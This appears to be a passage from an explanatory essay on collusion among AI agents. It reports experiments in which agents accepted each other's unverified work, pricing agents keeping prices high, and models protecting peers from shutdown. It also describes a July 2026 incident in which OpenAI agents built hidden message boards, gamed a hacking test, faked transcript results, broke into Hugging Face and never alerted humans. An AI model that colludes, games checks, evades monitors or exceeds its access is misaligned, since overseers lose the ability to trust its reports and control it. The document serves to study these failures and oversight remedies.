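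Shi and colleagues called a round collusive if both agents accepted without the log. Across ten models, 94% of runs had at least one collusive round. When Luo and colleagues rescored a fifth of the task sequences, the share of collusive rounds ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at its own tasks but colluded in 82% of rounds, so skill at the tasks did not prevent collusion.

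The agents took a few rounds to form the habit of accepting work without the log. Of 100 Qwen agents, 98 first wrote a note that loosened the rule. One wrote that it "shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". In Luo and colleagues' own run of the model, 13% of the work was faulty, and the agents accepted about four fifths of it.

A penalty meant to stop agents from accepting work without checking it has to grow as the work improves. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses a further *λ*. If a share *p* of the work is good, accepting everything scores better than rejecting everything whenever *λ* is below (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*). That threshold is about 11 when 87% of the work is good, 36 at 95% and 196 at 99%. Similarly, the better the heir's factory managers are, the larger the penalty she must threaten to make an auditor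 check their work, because an auditor who passes everything is nearly always right.

### Changing one thing at a time

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) asked what keeps the habit going once it has formed. The experiment used a shorter version of the game, in which the agents checked computer code and exchanged fewer messages. When a pair had accepted each other's work twice, Cahyono saved its history, then restarted from it many times with one thing changed. The experiment used 45 histories from three models, with 1,325 runs in total.

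Tirole's theory would predict that only the reward sustained the collusion, so the collusion should have stopped when the reward did. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted unverified work.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
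| Unexplained fine | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Fine with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| New partner, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion but not to maintain it. One DeepSeek agent noted that the reward was no longer paid and that it should still follow the protocol, but then accepted anyway.

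The fine for each acceptance without the log was 10 points, the same as the reward for a correct verdict, so an unverified acceptance could at best break even. Even so, an unexplained fine had no significant effect. A message that named the violation greatly reduced collusion in GPT-6-Luna but not in the other two models.

When the reward stopped, replacing one agent seemed to end collusion, but only because both agents had to accept for it to count. The newcomer always rejected, while the agent that stayed still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, in the order of the table. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept as well. Within five rounds, collusion had formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded again, whether or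 not one agent had stayed. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

Some simpler pricing programs stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to one particular opponent. The agents in Cahyono's game had instead learned to treat a summary as good enough, whoever their partner was. An heir who rotates her auditors but keeps the same manager and bonuses could have a similar problem.

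Wiping both memories removed the habit, but agents could learn it again if the reward continued. When Cahyono deleted only the agents' past messages, only their private notes or only the reasons for their verdicts, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. A developer can wipe everything, which no employer can do to an auditor, but the agents then lose anything useful they have learned about the work.

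These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono used only pairs that began colluding within ten rounds. Persistence also depends on the task. In a small trial with database questions, GPT-6-Luna agents that had been colluding did so in only 1 of 25 rounds after being told that the reward had stopped.

The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told colluding agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in Bob's work. Across the three models, Alice accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases. Agents with wiped memories accepted none. The change worked immediately and didn't require anyone to catch an agent breaking the rule first.

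This test measured whether Alice accepted bad work, not whether she always waited for the log. Luo and colleagues found that when untrained Qwen agents could send the complete log, they still accepted work without it in at least 35% of verdicts. So a rule that is impossible to follow is not the only reason agents skip the evidence.

### Does this deserve the name collusion?

The argument against calling it collusion is that the agents were adapting to a badly designed job. They had instructions both to follow the rule and to earn as many points as possible, but accurate feedback repeatedly showed them that obeying the rule gave the wrong answer. Cahyono regards accepting a summary as a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody can follow.

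Further tests on GPT-6-Luna support this reading. An auditor asked colluding agents whether the complete log had arrived and warned that their partner would lose 10 points if they answered "no". The agents had accepted work without the complete log in 50 of 60 verdicts, but all 60 answers were truthful. When Bob admitted that his work might be wrong and asked Alice to accept it as a favour, she accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. Agents conspiring to deceive their principal would probably have lied to the auditor. But a truthful "no" lost points for the partner, not for the agent answering, so the auditor's question doesn't show whether an agent would confess if it would lose points itself.

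The case for calling it collusion is that the agents were always allowed to reject each other's work, and at first they did. When they accepted it instead, both gained points while their principal received approvals without the evidence she had required. Some pairs openly agreed to accept each other's work, including 5 of the 15 Gemini pairs and 4 of the 15 DeepSeek pairs. The impossible rule may excuse how the habit began, but it is harder to excuse agents that continued after the reward had stopped, and Cahyono sees this persistence as the real problem.

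Collusion can arise from tacit habit as well as agreement, so the word fits pairs of agents that keep accepting each other's work to earn points, against their instructions. It fits GPT-6-Luna's pairs least well, because none of them made an explicit agreement and each agent may have reached the same conclusion separately, as correlated agents tend to do. The experiments do not show that the agents formed a secret plan against their principal. But an auditor who would have passed the brakes regardless of their condition gives the heir no information about them, whatever his reasons. Before she dismisses him for skipping a test, she should find out whether he had the time and equipment to do it.

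### Rewarding evidence instead of being right

Luo and colleagues trained the Qwen model to follow the rule, leaving the game unchanged. During training, a program checked whether the log had arrived and scored each verdict accordingly.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, work good | +1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No log | −1 | 0 |

Under these scores, an agent never benefits from accepting work it hasn't seen, however reliable the other agent is. Rejecting everything isn't the best strategy either, because a correct verdict based on the log scores higher.

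After fewer than 200 practice games, the share of collusive rounds fell from 65% to 1%. The agents did their own tasks about as well as before and accepted work about as often when they received a complete log. Across games with and without the message limit, they rejected 70% of faulty work, up from 25%. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted work without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. Because trained agents rejected work more often, they received feedback that a rejection was wrong more than three times as often as untrained agents did, but they rarely gave in.

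The training covered one game and one kind of rule. It also relied on a check that the agents could not influence, which a program could make by comparing two pieces of text. The heir could similarly refuse to pay her auditor unless an outside laboratory confirms that it sent him the test results.

### Rivals that keep prices high

Researchers have also studied AI agents that set prices for competing firms. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents sell similar products over many periods without communicating. Two agents instructed to maximise long-run profit charged about 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one agent sought only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less market data. It was still 21% when a larger model was paired with a smaller one. With three sellers the markup rose to 36%, but with five it was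 3%.

These results give some support to Drexler's argument that variety makes collusion harder, although using models of different sizes didn't have that effect. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the outcome also depends on how firms set up their agents. Agents that saw rivals' past prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries of past results and changed their pricing plans only occasionally moved towards competitive prices.

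Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. The higher prices hurt customers, while the firms that own the agents profit, so the agents may be serving their principals well. The heir would overpay if she asked several suppliers for bids and their AI agents all kept prices high.

### Coalitions inside a team

Companies may put many agents to work on a shared goal, and a few of them could benefit at the others' expense. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to measure this. Its agents divided up software jobs, scheduled meetings or moved patients and supplies between hospitals. Each agent's choices contributed to a team score, so the researchers could calculate what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently.

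Nakamura and colleagues define an agent's regret as the best score it could have achieved, given everyone else's choices, minus its actual score. A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If two members each have a regret of 1 point and the other four agents each have a regret of 4, the coalition's advantage is 3. They separately measure how far the whole team falls short of its best possible score, because a coalition can do well without hurting the team.

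They then gave two agents in each team a private channel, without suggesting any misuse. The agents at OpenAI in July 2026 had found an unintended way to communicate. Across 19 models, an AI judge rated the conversations about half a point more collusive, on a scale from 0 to 5, when the channel existed. But the coalition's average advantage did not rise significantly. It was higher in 11 of the 19 models, about what chance would produce.

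Some of the private messages could be read as ordinary teamwork, such as two agents agreeing not to take the same job. Nakamura and colleagues also found that some agents planned to favour themselves but then didn't. An heir who reads only her employees' messages might therefore punish harmless talk, while one who looks only at results might miss a plan that failed.

The researchers did find a significant advantage for one model, GPT-4.1 mini, in a larger test. They had chosen that model because it showed a large effect in the first test, so the result is only suggestive. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. This suggests that the heir should watch her finance chief more closely than most of her managers.

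Auditing helped when the researchers told two agents to form a coalition and maximise their joint score. Another copy of the same model read the private messages and reported any plan to the whole team. Over 40 matched pairs of runs, the audit reduced the coalition's average advantage from 3.8 points to 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for that reduction is wide, from 0.7 to 6.1 points. In a separate test, colluders spread a false claim about when a colleague was available. Agents believed the claim in 8 of 40 cases without a trustworthy record, and in none when they were given one.

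The audit depended on a monitor that could read every private message and had no reason to protect the coalition. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models it tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model from being shut down, although nobody had given them that goal. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), models acting as critics inflated the scores of weak models to keep them running, and some graded accurately only when they seemed to think people were watching. Like the auditor who wants the factory to survive, these critics didn't need a bribe to give a false report.

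Developers may be able to rely less on such monitors. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that simple programs that read models' internal activity detected secret signals in a card game almost perfectly, but were less reliable in other settings.

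## AI agents that coordinated and hid cheating in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages. They worked out how to cheat on the test they were taking and spent days trying to hide the cheating. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test wasn't designed to study collusion, and OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until it was over.

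Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, three outside researchers published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Cotra also wrote the story of the heir.

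### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can break into software. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. Many tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness could not yield the code. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. About 95% of those later involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards.

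On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same internal store of software packages, so it left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had found out how to calculate the hidden code for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted the code and passed, but they had read the published paper about the test and concluded that a grader would search their records for signs of cheating. They spent days trying to hide their cheating from this grader, although OpenAI did not use one, as Wijk and colleagues understand it.

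On 9 July, a second agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget received the first agent's notes and began to organise the work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the message board while it was active. Some agents tried to replace the practice programs with easier ones, and others tried to alter their own records or tamper with the grading. The agents named owners for shared tools and let one another veto plans, though one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 of them adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message.

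Some agents sought private data at Hugging Face that might show how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and the next day agents broke in. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 parts of Hugging Face's data-processing system and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or data.

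Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then the agents had not found a general way to fool the grader they imagined.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the software store since 12 May, when one needed a missing file and wrote "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the notes and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue.

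On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store, and staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet know about the board or its importance, and that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Like the German regulator that had the Wirecard allegations for more than a year, OpenAI had useful evidence before it acted.

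Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, because agents were by then breaking into OpenAI's systems. Staff connected the two events the next day, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

An agent's transcript lists the commands it ran and the results it received. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" appears to return "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests like this one. More careful fakes would have been harder to detect, so the true share may be higher. The investigators saw no sign that, by 13 July, agents had managed to rewrite older entries.

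OpenAI says the attempts it observed to manipulate these records did not affect the final logs that its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found faked results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from those transcripts, but neither report states whether they do.

The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, held only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. OpenAI later ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. To test how complete the enlarged set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had posted them. They found the likely agent for 99.

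The investigators discovered the faked results only after receiving this larger set. An earlier search for deception had missed the faked results, so a report written after the second of the investigators' three visits would have left them out. An heir could copy the completeness check without understanding brakes, by picking 100 deliveries from her suppliers' books and seeing whether her own company's accounts include them.

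The agents were much less guarded in their written reasoning. Many wanted to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in doing the same to their reasoning, which a grader with the full transcript could also have read. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what had happened, and such monitoring works only while agents keep writing down what they intend to do.

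### Nobody raised the alarm

Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or the attack. They found between three and six, and none of them did so. One reasoned that reporting the exposed credentials was not its task. Another concluded that there was no user to tell. None looked for a way to report. Some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the proper authority.

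The agents knew what they were keeping silent about. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, then decided to continue.

At least one agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious, but didn't report it. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person. An heir could have employees like these, who refuse to sign a false test record but don't tell the heir that someone else signed it.

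Correlated choices could explain the silence, but so could a very low chance that any one agent would report. If 1,200 agents decided independently and each had a 0.25% chance of reporting, there would still be a 5% chance that none did. The transcripts are not enough to determine how independent the agents were, but they do show that the agents hardly ever thought of telling a human.

A developer could try to address the agents' two main reasons for staying silent by giving agents an obvious way to report and telling them that reporting is part of every task. Neither report tests whether these agents would have used such a channel. OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident includes more monitoring and training for honesty, but it does not list a way for agents to report one another.

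### A participant reads the evidence

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and more evidence than they could read. The message board held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access to the model. Its reports came to well over a thousand pages, so the investigators often had to accept its conclusions without checking them.

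GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. An heir would be in the same position if she asked one of the brake manager's accomplices to summarise the factory's records because nobody else could read them in time.

Wijk and colleagues caught the model making several mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had described the change in harmless-sounding terms. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

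The investigators found no case in which the model lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading about so much collusion might have made the model more likely to collude. Without the model, though, they could have examined far less evidence in the time they had.

Some findings depend less on the model's honesty than others. The investigators compared 20 of their reconstructed times with exact times from OpenAI, and another researcher with the data could recount the messages. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is harder to check, because a model that was protecting the agents would have reported the same thing. OpenAI's own review also found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, but OpenAI is not a neutral source on its own models.

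Hugging Face faced a smaller version of the problem, with a log of more than 17,000 events. It first gave the log to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model from another developer that it could run on its own computers. It did not yet know which model had attacked it, so it avoided using a participant only by luck. Investigators could deliberately choose an unrelated model to reread a sample of the evidence. The unrelated model might still make the same mistakes as the first if both had learned from similar text, but it would have no part in the attack to conceal.

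### Why the agents did it

Wijk and colleagues had the model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
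| Shared tools or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These reasons explain what the agents hoped to gain, but not why they cheated together to get it. The strongest evidence on that question concerns the impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents in Shi and colleagues' experiment also began to collude under a rule they could not satisfy.

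An agent with an impossible task could still have stopped and said so. OpenAI had trained the internal research model to be highly persistent, and found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. Some of this increase may be because agents that ran for longer had more time to discover the board.

Training had also rewarded agents for persisting with tasks by breaking the rules. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer it was using, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. As in Holmström and Milgrom's theory, the reward measured whether the agent finished the post but not whether it stayed within the rules.

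OpenAI also trains its models to cooperate through an official communication tool. During training, agents without the tool occasionally improvised channels, and the training reinforced this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. The research model was also in training while the May message board existed. This evidence fits OpenAI's explanation but does not show that a model without the cooperation training would have behaved differently.

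Some agents went beyond exchanging tips and risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. One promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the result could help hundreds of others. The first agent weighed the loss of its remaining budget against fairness and apparently went ahead.

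Wijk and colleagues saw only a few explicit trades and no clear attempts to free-ride. Tirole's remedy of making side payments harder would have done little here, because the agents mostly helped one another without making trades.

Most of the agents were copies of one model, so they may have tended to make the same choices. Two of them invented personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, and the second apparently did not know about the first. At least three agents apparently faked results before another agent published a method that spread widely. Agents also understood one another's cryptic messages surprisingly quickly, perhaps because they had learned the same things and were working on similar tasks.

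But agents also copied one another, which can look like independent agreement. The agent that started the main board saw others posting and concluded that they had all discovered the idea at the same time, although its own message had inspired them. GPT-5.6 Sol also joined in, so the behaviour was not limited to one model. Agents sometimes disagreed, as the veto and the refusal show. The incident therefore supports the worry about correlated agents, but we cannot tell from it how much of their behaviour came from being copies and how much came from talking to each other.

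### Doubts about the accounts

Some of the language in these accounts may make software sound too human. After Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models might not have considered their behaviour cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira thought it was fairly cautiously exploring what it could do.

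The transcripts partly support this view. The agents wanted to pass a test and showed little sign of wanting to harm Hugging Face. But many recognised that they did not have permission. One wrote that the user had authorised only the practice server, not Hugging Face's systems.

The apparent generosity is harder to interpret. Agents described some of their actions as altruistic, but a model trained on human writing may use human terms for whatever it does. Agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Many of the volunteers also believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose. Wijk and colleagues warn that GPT-5.6 Sol may have chosen examples that make the coordination look more impressive than it was. OpenAI let them publish only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning, so many of the published examples are paraphrases.

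None of this changes what the agents did. An heir who finds false test records can stop relying on them without knowing whether the employee acted from loyalty, habit or a misread instruction. But she would need to know the cause before choosing a remedy, since a clearer instruction would help only if the employee had misread the original.

A more serious limitation is that OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine. Their inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the May message board and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI. The agreed questions also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response, how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI's explanations about persistence and trained cooperation therefore rest on its own analysis.

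OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it depends on good relationships with AI companies. The investigators acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. Pollution auditors in Gujarat faced a stronger form of this pressure, because the plants they audited chose and paid them. To its credit, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them the larger set of transcripts that exposed the faked results.

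### A second message board

Outside researchers found the next case without OpenAI's help. On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, as Willison (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The researchers had found 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's on an obscure German wiki, a website that visitors can edit. According to the researchers, whom Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 472*, the agents' task required looking up information online. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it.

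The agents found a way to write on the wiki anyway, and used it to ask for and share answers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 different names that agents gave themselves over six weeks. The number of agents could differ, since an agent can use more than one name.

Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had soon found similar traces on a dozen more websites. The researchers believed that these agents were separate from the group that had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteer researchers kept finding more sites.

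OpenAI had attributed the July incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The second board makes that explanation less reassuring because it shows that agents improvised communication in more than one test, though it doesn't show that attacks like the one on Hugging Face are common. OpenAI researchers had already told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. People have reported similar boards among other companies' agents.

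Von Arx and colleagues needed no permission to read a public wiki, so OpenAI could not limit what they examined there, but they could see only what the agents had posted. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' private reasoning, on terms OpenAI had agreed to. An heir would learn most from an outsider who can inspect both the factory's files and the brakes on the road, and whom the factory manager cannot send away.

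### Safeguards since the incident

In May, an agent that could not find a file asked other agents for help instead of reporting the problem to the people in charge. In July, an agent that could not solve its task did the same. OpenAI plans to train its models to be more honest about their actions and failures, but its report gives no results from this training.

OpenAI has early results on restraining agents. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model tries to break into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Using the software and instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could reduce the rate to less than 1% of what it was with the simpler instructions that OpenAI gives research models. The test does not measure whether an agent that stays within bounds also reports that its task is impossible. If an employee never cheats but also never mentions that the testing machine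 is broken, the heir may still sell untested brakes.

Developers would depend less on what agents report if they could read a model's internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, and that Lindsey's team has shifted to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into ordinary text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production.

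OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to more of its training and testing. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 27 June, the staff on call had learned of a message board but let the run continue.
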